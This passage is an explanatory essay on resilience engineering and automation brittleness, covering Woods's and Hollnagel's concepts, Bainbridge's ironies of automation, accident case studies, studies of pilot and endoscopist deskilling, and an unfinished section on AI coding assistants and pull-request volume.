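# Resilience engineering and the brittleness of automation

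## What resilience engineering is and what it means by brittleness

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how people and machines together keep complex work going when events fall outside what designers planned for, and why they sometimes fail to. Its researchers have worked in cockpits, emergency rooms, power plants, space mission control and, more recently, companies that run large internet services. Much of their writing is about automation, meaning any machine, program or AI system that does work a person did or could do, including giving advice. The operator is the person who runs, supervises or takes over from automation, such as a pilot, a nurse or an engineer on call.

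In most safety methods, analysts list the known hazards and add a control for each one. Resilience engineers are more interested in what happens when a problem arises that wasn't on the list.

### From Three Mile Island to a new field

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down while its operators misunderstood what was happening inside it. Safety specialists had no good theory of how trained operators could misread a reactor in this way. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher, studied how control-room operators think. His work influenced younger researchers, including Erik Hollnagel, also Danish, and David Woods, an American psychologist who spent most of the 1980s improving control-room displays at Westinghouse.

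Hollnagel and Woods named their approach cognitive systems engineering in a 1983 paper that a journal reprinted in 1999. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999) describes earlier work on people and machines as dealing mainly with the physical and physiological side, such as whether an operator can reach a switch or read a dial. Hollnagel and Woods wanted to study the thinking in the operator and the equipment together.

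Resilience engineering grew out of this two decades later. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, and Woods advised the investigators. In October 2004 fourteen safety researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, and in 2006 Hollnagel, Woods and the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson published *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) criticises Hollnagel's later ideas. In the 2006 book's prologue, Woods and Hollnagel complain that hindsight dominates safety work, with organisations studying an accident they have had and then working to prevent that accident from happening again. Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience Engineering*, a review of the field's first twenty years by people who work in it, also trace its origin partly to dissatisfaction with linear accident models, which explain an accident as a chain of causes.

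### The basic terms

The vocabulary is abstract, but an ordinary supermarket is enough to illustrate it.

A supermarket is a sociotechnical system, in which people, machines, rules and organisations produce a result together. If the queue is too long, the cause may be a slow cashier, a faulty scanner, a refund rule that needs a manager's signature, or a head office that cut the evening shift, so replacing the scanner helps only if the scanner was the problem.

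A joint cognitive system is a smaller unit, made up of people and machines that perceive, decide and act as one, and researchers judge it by how well they perform together. One example is a self-checkout machine that weighs each bag and the employee who comes over when the weight looks wrong. A very sensitive scale catches more unscanned items, but it also stops so many honest customers that the employee starts waving everyone through. The machine and employee together then catch fewer thieves than they did with a less sensitive scale.

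Every system has a competence envelope, the range of situations it can handle given its design and how people actually run it. A supermarket can cope with a busy Friday, a late delivery or one broken till, but probably not with all three at once during a flood.

Robustness is the ability to absorb disturbances that designers foresaw. For example, if a shop's tills have a backup battery because somebody expected power cuts, customers hardly notice a ten-minute cut.

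Brittleness is a rapid fall in performance when events push a system beyond its competence envelope. Suppose a shop accepts only cards and the payment network fails. Sales fall from normal to zero within a minute, even though the shelves are full and all the staff are at work. A backup battery doesn't help, because the power is still on.

The opposite of brittleness is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond the competence envelope when surprised. In another shop where the card terminals have also failed, the manager lets regular customers sign for their groceries and pay tomorrow. Trade is slower and some money will be lost, but people go home with food. No procedure covers this, but it works because the manager knows the customers and has the authority to decide.

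Saturation is the point at which current demands use up all of a system's capacity to respond. Suppose that on the Saturday before Christmas, a supermarket has every till open and every employee at one. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but if a jar breaks in an aisle, nobody is free to sweep up the glass.

### Two definitions of brittleness

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, a short 2016 paper by Woods, defines brittleness in two ways. The descriptive definition is a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries for handling disturbance. This definition compares systems to materials, some of which bend under load before they fail while others snap. Woods uses "boundary" to mean a transition zone, which may be crisp or blurred, fixed or moving, and which the people in charge may understand well or badly.

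This definition is easy to apply after a collapse but much less useful for judging beforehand whether a system is brittle, so Woods adds an operational definition. A unit (a team, a machine, a department) has some capacity for manoeuvre, meaning the range of things it can still do in response to events. Saturation occurs when responding to current demands exhausts that capacity. Woods defines the risk of saturation by comparing the remaining capacity with the capacity that present and upcoming demands will need. A unit is brittle when it has too little graceful extensibility to manage that risk.

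Two hypothetical emergency rooms each have twelve staffed treatment bays, ten of them full. On an ordinary evening, patients arrive one at a time as others leave, and the two free bays are enough. Then a bus crash sends fifteen injured people to each, leaving both thirteen bays short. In one hospital, the other wards have agreed in advance to send nurses, the corridor has oxygen points, and the scanner team knows to clear its list. The other hospital has made none of these preparations. A count of free bays an hour earlier would have rated the two emergency rooms the same, but only the second was brittle in the operational sense. Woods also uses a mass-casualty event in *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview with the software engineering magazine Increment, to argue that no unit has enough extensibility of its own. Neighbouring units have to recognise that it is at risk of saturation and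 step in while there is still time. His formal theory of graceful extensibility develops this idea for whole networks of units.

The operational definition is an improvement, but it is harder to use for measurement than it sounds. Woods gives no unit or formula for capacity for manoeuvre in the 2016 paper, and when "upcoming demands" are surprises, nobody knows them in advance. He also introduces graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness and then defines brittleness as a shortage of graceful extensibility, so each term depends on the other. In practice, as Woods acknowledges, the evidence comes from case studies in which researchers reconstruct episodes where people stretched a system successfully and others where the system failed.

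Woods and his colleague Matthieu Branlat used such cases to identify three ways that systems give way. In decompensation, a system runs out of responses because trouble spreads faster than people can mobilise against it. Groups may also work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own goals in a way that makes the others' work harder. Or an organisation gets stuck in an outdated approach and explains away evidence that it has stopped working. Woods's example of this last pattern is Columbia, where he says NASA discounted such evidence under production pressure.

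### Four meanings of "resilience"

The word "resilience" causes much confusion because engineers, ecologists, psychologists and business writers all use it differently. Woods (2015) sorts the technical uses into four groups in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*. A regional electricity company can illustrate all four.

Resilience as rebound means recovering from a shock and returning to normal, as when a storm cuts the power and repair crews restore it by the next evening. Resilience as robustness means withstanding the shock, as when the power poles stay up through the storm. Improving one can weaken the other. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* points out that composite power poles are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make rebound harder. A company that asks its engineers for "more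 resilience" without saying which kind may therefore get less of the kind it wanted.

Resilience as graceful extensibility is the company's ability to cope with a storm that its system wasn't designed to handle. For example, floodwater might close the roads and keep spare poles from reaching the broken lines, so the company has to borrow boats and generators and decide which hospital gets power first. Sustained adaptability, the remaining use of the term, concerns whether the company's structure will still let it adapt in thirty years, after its customers have put solar panels on their roofs and the old plans no longer match the grid.

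Woods thinks resilience engineering should concentrate on graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. According to Herrera and colleagues, he considers it misleading to equate resilience with robustness, which already had a well-established name. He had made a similar distinction in the 2006 book. All systems adapt to some extent, so in *Essential Characteristics of Resilience* Woods reserves the word "resilience" for handling disruptions that a system's existing ways of adapting cannot cover.

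Woods is more concerned with what he calls model surprise than with rare events. Model surprise occurs when the world has changed and people's understanding of their own system no longer fits it. Risk analysts commonly rank events by how often they happen and how much harm they do, which treats a surprise as a rare event, but better estimates of frequency don't correct an outdated understanding. In the Increment interview, Woods distinguishes reliability, which is a record of past performance, from the ability to cope with what comes next. He says NASA's mission controllers constantly rehearsed anomalies without expecting any particular one to occur, to practise the teamwork they would need for a failure they hadn't thought of.

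### Hollnagel's four potentials

Hollnagel took the field in a somewhat different direction by describing resilient performance through four potentials, or abilities: responding to what happens, monitoring what could soon matter, learning from what has happened, and anticipating what may come later. Hollnagel (2010) insists that an organisation needs all four, so excelling at some does not make up for lacking another. An organisation that can only respond, for instance, always reacts late and survives only if each emergency ends before the next begins.

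Researchers turn the potentials into a set of questions about a particular workplace, called the Resilience Analysis Grid. The answers show how well placed the organisation is at that moment. The grid is popular and practical for managers to use, but Herrera and colleagues report that Hollnagel himself said the model rests on pragmatic reasoning rather than empirical data. He later suggested adding the potentials to plan, communicate and adapt.

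Hollnagel also rejects the contrast on which Woods builds. In *Resilience Engineering*, a page on his website, he argues against defining resilience through any pair of opposites, including brittleness. The 2006 definition he quotes described resilience as the ability to keep or regain a stable state after a major mishap or under continuous stress. In his later wording, a resilient system adjusts before, during or after events, which include opportunities as well as disturbances. He wants researchers to study how work normally succeeds, and eventually to separate resilience from safety altogether.

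Hollnagel and Woods differ less than this suggests. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) credits Hollnagel with the view that resilience is something a system does, and lists four capacities: anticipating, being ready to respond, learning, and synchronising the work of different groups. Three of these are close to Hollnagel's. The two differ mainly in where they tell a researcher to look. In a hospital ward, a researcher following Hollnagel would ask how the staff get through an ordinary day, while one following Woods would ask about the night the ward ran out of beds. Woods's approach is more useful for automation, because the trouble with automation tends to appear at the limits of what it can do.

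### What the account claims about automation

Three claims about automation run through this literature, and they are worth keeping apart because the evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

One claim in resilience engineering is that automation changes people's work instead of removing it. Researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can replace a person in a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. A supermarket that installs self-checkout no longer needs an employee to scan the groceries, but it does need one to watch the machines, clear false alarms and check the ages of people buying wine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in 1983, about industrial control rooms. The claim would be weakened if automation regularly took over tasks without giving anyone something new to monitor, correct or prepare for.

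Another claim is that every automated system has a competence envelope narrower than its owners think. Woods says of systems in general that they are "more brittle than stakeholders realize". His explanation is that people in many roles notice trouble early and fill the gaps, so managers see good results and credit the design. He adds that pursuing efficiency improves average performance but makes large collapses a greater share of failures, though he gives no figures for this. Selection bias is also a problem, because researchers mostly study systems that have already surprised somebody. A fair test needs records of what the owners believed beforehand, which are hard to find. An automation surprise, in which automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot at once explain, shows that the operators misunderstood the system, but not necessarily that its designers did.

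The remaining claim is that people supply most of the adaptation beyond the envelope. Sometimes this is a takeover, when an operator assumes control from automation because something has gone wrong, and sometimes it is a repair that is never recorded in an incident report. Woods goes further and calls this work "a fundamentally human capability", however much technology assists it. His description implies both that people do the adapting now and that only people ever could. Case studies can support the first claim but can't establish the second, which is much stronger. Woods was also writing in 2018, before the present generation of AI systems.

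Together, the claims about narrow envelopes and human adaptation are also hard to refute, because a proponent can attribute any failure of an automated system to brittleness and any success to people covering for it. Researchers can avoid this problem by examining particular cases closely enough to see who or what did the adapting.

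## What automation leaves to the control-room operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the job that remains for the operator once a designer has automated everything they know how to automate. It deals mainly with chemical plants, power stations and other process industries, where operators sit in a control room and keep temperatures, pressures and flows at the right level. Bainbridge argued that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more crucial, although people expected automation to make the operator less important. She called this an irony, meaning a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what people might expect.

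Suppose an operator has run a chemical reactor by hand for ten years and is good at it. He watches the temperature and turns a valve that lets in cooling water. Then the company installs a computer that reads the temperature and turns the valve for him.

### The leftover job

The designer of an automated system may want to remove the operator as unreliable and inefficient. Bainbridge answers that designers' own mistakes can also be a major source of trouble in a running plant. She gives no figures, because the people who had collected them found them hard to interpret and were reluctant to publish. Her more important point is that the operator still has to do whatever the designer can't think how to automate. These tasks may not add up to a sensible job, and often nobody has thought about what help the operator needs to do them.

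At the reactor, the operator now has to watch the computer to check that it is working. If it isn't, he has to call someone more experienced or take over the valve himself. Most of Bainbridge's paper explains why this is harder than his old job, even though it sounds easier.

### Taking over

When an experienced operator wants to raise the temperature by ten degrees, he makes a few valve movements and the temperature climbs smoothly to the new level. A beginner turns the valve too far, sees the temperature overshoot and corrects too much, so it swings around the target. The difference lies largely in knowing how far to turn the valve and when. Bainbridge says this skill fades without use, so after a few years of watching the computer, the experienced operator may be a beginner again.

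The operator will also have trouble interpreting what he sees. If the temperature swings after he takes over, either the reactor is faulty or he has misjudged the valve, and he can't easily tell which. Correcting his own errors gives him extra work. He is also probably taking over because something has already gone wrong, so the usual valve movements may not be the right ones. Bainbridge concludes that an operator at this moment needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has made him less skilled and busier.

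Finding the fault takes a different kind of skill, because the operator has to remember how the reactor behaves and reason from that. People retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often. They also develop this kind of knowledge only by trying things and seeing whether they work, so a classroom course is a poor replacement. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned their trade on manual ones. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

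Even operators who have forgotten nothing need time to catch up when they take over from a computer. Operators who ran the reactor by hand always had in mind what it was doing, what they had just done to it and what they would need to do next. They sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this awareness. Operators who take over from a computer in an emergency have to make their first decisions without that awareness.

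### Watching

A company might decide that the operator should only watch and call a supervisor when something looks wrong, but the supervisor hasn't operated the valve for years either. Bainbridge also doubts that anyone can do the watching. She cites experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1950, and says that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

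An alarm can monitor the process in place of the operator, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks, and people don't pay close attention to equipment that has worked well for a long time. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even if an operator could stay alert all night, he couldn't check the computer's decisions as it made them. The company bought the computer because it can take more variables into account than a person can, faster and more precisely. A setting he wouldn't have chosen may therefore be a fault, or it may be better than his own choice. He can judge only whether the decisions look broadly acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task", which is right for fast decisions whose results are hard to judge. It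 is too strong as a general rule, because an operator who could never have calculated the best valve setting can still see that a tank is overflowing.

Bainbridge also points out that the job is boring yet carries a lot of responsibility, and that it gives the operator no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual.

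### Faults that automatic control hides

Suppose scale slowly builds up inside the reactor's cooling pipe. As less water gets through, the computer opens the valve wider to keep the temperature steady. For a month, the operator sees no change in temperature. Once the valve is fully open, the computer can't compensate for further clogging, and the temperature climbs. An operator working by hand would probably have noticed that he was opening the valve further every day.

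Bainbridge says automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until the failure is beyond control. In resilience engineering terms, the controller is approaching saturation while its performance still looks normal. She wants the automatic system to detect unusual movements as well as correct them. At the reactor, an alarm could sound when the valve is much further open than usual, even if the temperature is perfect.

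Bainbridge writes that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a machine that gets slightly worse each day is hard to monitor for failure. Engineers at the time listed graceful degradation, or getting worse gradually under strain, as an advantage of people over machines, but she did not want designers to copy it in machines. Her objection does not apply to graceful extensibility, which is a different property.

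An airliner failed in much the same way as the reactor. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017), a retrospective by a former US accident investigator, describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines on the way from Taipei to San Francisco. The uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side. The autopilot corrected with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disconnected. The aircraft went into a steep spiral dive, and the pilots recovered it seconds before it would have hit the sea. The alert and disconnection made the failure obvious, but a warning helps only while the operator can still act, and this one came after the autopilot had used up all its room for correction.

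### Bainbridge's remedies and their limits

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a process can go wrong and how much it costs to stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the plant shut itself down when something fails. The company might lose a batch of chemicals, but nobody would have to take over. An aircraft in flight can't shut itself down. Some failures, as in certain nuclear reactors, develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to respond. The automatic response has to be reliable in such cases, whatever it costs. If designers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the plant.

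Operators need to keep up their skills to handle slower failures. "Ironies of Automation" suggests letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If a company finds that idea laughable, it has to provide simulator practice instead. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic and expensive one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

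Even an expensive simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wants operators trained in general problem-solving strategies rather than in a fixed response to each fault. Written procedures can't cover everything either, so companies rely on operators to notice the gaps and fill them. She finds it ironic that companies train people to follow instructions and then put them in the control room to provide intelligence.

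Her other suggestions also have drawbacks. More alarms help until there are so many flashing red lights that they confuse the operator. A computer could make decisions slowly enough, and by simple enough methods, for the operator to follow, but the plant might then run less efficiently. Some people had proposed adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, but she rejects this because operators would stop trusting the system.

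She does not conclude that companies should automate less. In one pair of experiments she cites, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit simulator. Computer help may therefore be most useful when people are already busy. Her final irony is that the automated plant that works best, and so hardly ever needs its operator, may need to spend the most on training him. Its manager is also likely to find the training budget hardest to justify.

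### What has held up

Strauch worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board and took part in several of the investigations he describes. He compares Bainbridge's paper with later accidents, some of which fit it closely.

On one cruise ship, the captain and his deputy entered the wrong sea conditions into an automatic navigation system. The ship began to wander, and alarms sounded because it had reached its steering limit. The two officers raised the limit to silence the alarms, which made the steering worse. They then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. He saw the ship making turns he couldn't explain, so he disconnected the system and steered by hand. His corrections produced larger and larger swings, as with the beginner at the reactor, until the ship leaned 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board. It supports Bainbridge's point about awareness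 more than her point about fading skills, because the mate didn't know what settings the other officers had chosen and could hardly have steered well without knowing.

A 2010 oil spill in Michigan tested two of the usual safeguards, alarms and supervisors. When a pipeline broke, alarms sounded almost at once in a control room in Edmonton, Canada. The operators thought the cause was a harmless gap in the flow of oil, and twice they pumped more oil into the broken pipe. They called in supervisors, who agreed with them. The mistake lasted more than 17 hours, until a company employee reported from the site. More than 800,000 gallons escaped and the clean-up cost over a billion dollars. The operators had trained on simulators, but the sessions had become routine and did not prepare them for this situation.

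Strauch also found that companies don't always follow the advice that would cost them least. One airline told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. In 2013 one of its crews crashed at San Francisco after failing to notice that the automation was no longer controlling the plane's speed.

These accidents show that failures of the kind Bainbridge described happen, but not how often. Strauch chose them because they illustrate Bainbridge's argument, and nobody compiles a similar list of uneventful takeovers. He also reports that accidents in aviation, refineries and nuclear power have become rarer. In 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year, while when he wrote, its most recent fatal commercial jet crash was the one in 2013. He credits better equipment, training and oversight, among other things.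 So Bainbridge may be right about how automated systems fail, even though they now fail less often than the systems they replaced.

In experiments by Wickens and Kessel, cited by Strauch, people noticed failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. This is cleaner evidence than accidents provide. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed case studies from three fields in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* and concluded, much as Strauch did, that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

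### Do airline pilots forget how to fly?

Accident reports are poor evidence that skills decay, because investigators rarely know how good the operators were before. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested pilots directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They started from a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and then retested them. Those pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues asked whether automation similarly affects pilots who fly every week but do less of the flying themselves.

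In a simulator study, 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away) with different amounts of automation. They averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. All 16 had learned to fly by hand from basic instruments, but only two said they ever switched off all the automatic aids to keep in practice.

The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot on. In the two hand-flown conditions they did so on 11 and 7 occasions, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did worse during the missed approach, when a pilot has a lot to do quickly. In one of the hand-flown conditions, they failed to hold the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

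The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that a computer normally handles. Casner and colleagues asked them to navigate by older radio beacons, without the computer that usually keeps track of the route. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But four failed to set the final approach course, seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such errors.

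The researchers also disabled the cockpit's fault warnings and fed the pilots false readings. When an altimeter lagged, every pilot noticed, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. False airspeed readings, which also preceded the pilots' takeover from the autopilot on Air France 447 in 2009, caused the most trouble. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

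These results partly correct Bainbridge's account, which began with the loss of manual skill. The pilots' manual skill lasted well, perhaps partly because many pilots still fly by hand now and then, while a plant operator may never operate a valve by hand. The knowledge needed to work out what is happening, which was Bainbridge's other worry, proved fragile. Pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults, which is the limit of simulators that Bainbridge described.

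Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the automation flies. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and pilots who concentrate badly might daydream and make errors for reasons unrelated to automation.

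The study's main weakness is that the researchers tested each pilot only once. They had no record of how well the pilots navigated before spending years with automation, and no comparison group that had flown without it. Forgetting is the most likely explanation, since all 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in radio navigation and none still practised it, but the study can't show how much they forgot.

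### Finding polyps without the AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) does include measurements of doctors' performance from before and after the introduction of AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the clinics switched it on for some days and off for others.

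The researchers compared examinations in the three months before the AI system arrived with examinations on AI-off days in the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors did both. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On AI-on days in the later period, the rate was 25.3%, which was better than on AI-off days but no better than what the doctors had achieved before they had the system. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse when it is off, then earlier trials that compared AI-on with AI-off examinations exaggerated how much AI helps.

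Omer Ahmad of University College London, in a comment quoted by the science news service Scimex, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. That claim is too strong, because the clinics also changed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

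Chance may also explain some of the fall. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12 points, while clinics that started low changed less. A clinic that has an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three, with or without new equipment. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and the problem with the waiting lists.

Even if the effect is real, it may not be a loss of skill. The doctors had on average more than 27 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time did not cause the fall, because the skills of such experienced people are unlikely to change much in a few months. But that also makes it hard to believe that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like. They probably got used to waiting for the marker on the screen and searched less actively when it wasn't there. The researchers similarly suggest that doctors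 who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A habit like that might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas a forgotten skill would need retraining.

In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably, as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably handles part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They consider this dangerous only if a hospital lets doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off, a clinical version of Bainbridge's hands-on period. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's authors call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say the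 field still has to find out whether the effect is real. The original paper proposes randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in a random order.

### People who never learned the skill

The pilots and the Polish doctors had learned their work thoroughly before automation took over part of it. Someone who starts a career with automation may never learn the skill, and a before-and-after comparison of their work would show no decline.

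Bainbridge expected this problem. Besides worrying about later generations of operators, she noted that people remember information better when they have had to think about what it means. She speculated that an operator might therefore learn little about a plant from a display so clear that it takes no thought to read. Likewise, she pointed out that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in working things out. Her point about displays describes the situation of many people who now learn a trade with an AI assistant.

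In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, most participants said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, searching and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, because the AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design. These accounts are weak evidence of a missing skill, because people are poor judges of what they would have learned otherwise. Not every missing skill is a loss, either. A developer who can't remember a command may manage well, but one who can't tell when the AI's code is wrong is in the position of Bainbridge's monitor.

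Automation can also hide a missing skill. Strauch describes the captain of a small airliner that crashed on its approach to Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. He had failed his first flight test as a first officer and his first as a captain, both times having trouble with instrument approaches, in which a pilot lands by instruments rather than by sight. At another airline, only about 2% of pilots failed such tests. He passed both tests on the second attempt, and according to a colleague he then usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. On this aircraft the autopilot controlled the flight path but not the speed. In snow and freezing cloud, he concentrated on the path and let the aircraft slow until it stalled.

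Practice with the automation off would have exposed his weakness, but he would have needed proper teaching to correct it. Casner and colleagues give a similar warning about their most reassuring result, that pilots' hand flying survived years of automation. It survived because the pilots had learned it well early on, and the finding may no longer hold if airlines cut back on that training.

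## Where the work goes when a monitor or a coding assistant arrives

Bainbridge described the tasks that remain after a company has automated everything else. Automation also creates new tasks, because somebody has to set it up, operate it and check its output. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, and David Woods watched this happen in operating rooms when a new patient monitor arrived. Thirty years after they published their study, software companies are seeing something similar with AI that writes code.

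### A new monitor for heart surgery

During heart surgery, an anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious and watches signs such as blood pressure and heart rhythm. The work is quiet at times and very busy at others, such as the minutes when the patient comes off the heart-lung machine and the heart has to pump on its own again.

Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, followed the introduction of a computerised monitor through 22 procedures. The monitor brought many readings together in one computer system, so anaesthetists no longer had to gather them from separate devices. But they now had to operate the computer, and this extra work tended to come when they were already busy.

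In a simplified example, an anaesthetist using a shelf of separate devices can find the blood pressure at a glance because it is always in the same place. A single screen has less room, so the anaesthetist may have to open a menu to see some readings. This takes a few seconds in a quiet hour, but when the patient's blood pressure is falling, the anaesthetist needs several readings at once and has to work through menus while giving drugs and talking to the surgeon.

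The anaesthetists adapted partly through what Cook and Woods call system tailoring, changing the device to suit the way they already worked. An anaesthetist might choose one screen layout before the operation and keep it throughout. They also used task tailoring, changing their own routines to suit the device, for example by doing a fiddly step before the busy period.

Tailoring also has drawbacks. An anaesthetist who never changes the layout gives up flexibility that the hospital paid for, and one who does a step early has to remember to do it. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, a companion paper, warns that automation can have unanticipated effects if it adds work at peak times or changes how people cope with a heavy load.

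This kind of observation is good for learning how a burden arises, but it can't measure the burden's size well. Cook and Woods also watched people who were new to the device, so some of the trouble may have faded with practice.

### Clumsy automation

The aviation psychologist Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for airliner automation that helps most when work is light and adds the most work when it is heavy. A slide deck from GSAW (2013), a workshop on satellite ground systems, quotes his complaint that automation in some cockpits "creates bottlenecks where pilots are least able to deal with them".

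A car's navigation system can be clumsy in this sense. It gives directions on an empty motorway, where the driver hardly needs them, but if the police close a city road, the driver may have to enter a new route in heavy traffic.

Average time saved is therefore a poor measure of whether automation helps. Suppose a monitor saves an anaesthetist 20 minutes during the quiet parts of an operation but needs two minutes of attention during the five busiest minutes. It saves 18 minutes overall, but takes up 40% of the anaesthetist's time during those five minutes.

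Not all automation in the operating room is clumsy. *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography* (1997) measured what anaesthetists did during heart surgery. Automated record keeping modestly reduced the time they spent on records before the heart-lung machine took over, and it had no effect on their vigilance or on several measures of workload. It probably did no harm because it replaced a chore and required little extra work. Echocardiography, in which the anaesthetist examines the heart with an ultrasound probe in the patient's gullet, was associated with a higher workload and possibly lower vigilance. The extra work may well be worth it, because the probe provides information that wasn't available before.

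### The substitution myth and Fitts lists

A hospital believes the substitution myth if it expects a new monitor to leave the anaesthetist's job unchanged except for less visual checking. An old and popular design method encourages this belief. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better. People are better at improvising and using judgement, for instance, while machines are better at fast, repetitive work. A designer can use such a list to assign each task to whichever does it better. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), this approach later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

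In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that lists of what people and machines each do better cannot improve coordination between them. Dividing tasks this way assumes a fixed amount of work to share out, but automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods prefer to ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

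A Fitts list for the heart-surgery monitor would assign collecting and displaying readings to the machine and judgement to the anaesthetist. Neither side of the list would include operating the monitor, because nobody had to do that until the hospital bought it.

Dekker and Woods go too far in dismissing the method entirely. Somebody still has to decide which tasks to automate, and a list that included the new tasks and when they would arise could have warned the hospital. But designers often don't know what the new tasks are until they have watched people use the machine.

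### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before somebody merges it into the program.

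*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Other changes at the company also contributed to this increase, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as the developer used it more. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue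 that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer code isn't necessarily more useful, since AI-generated code can be wordy. Still, the developers were producing more code, and the company expected somebody to check it.

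### Who read the code

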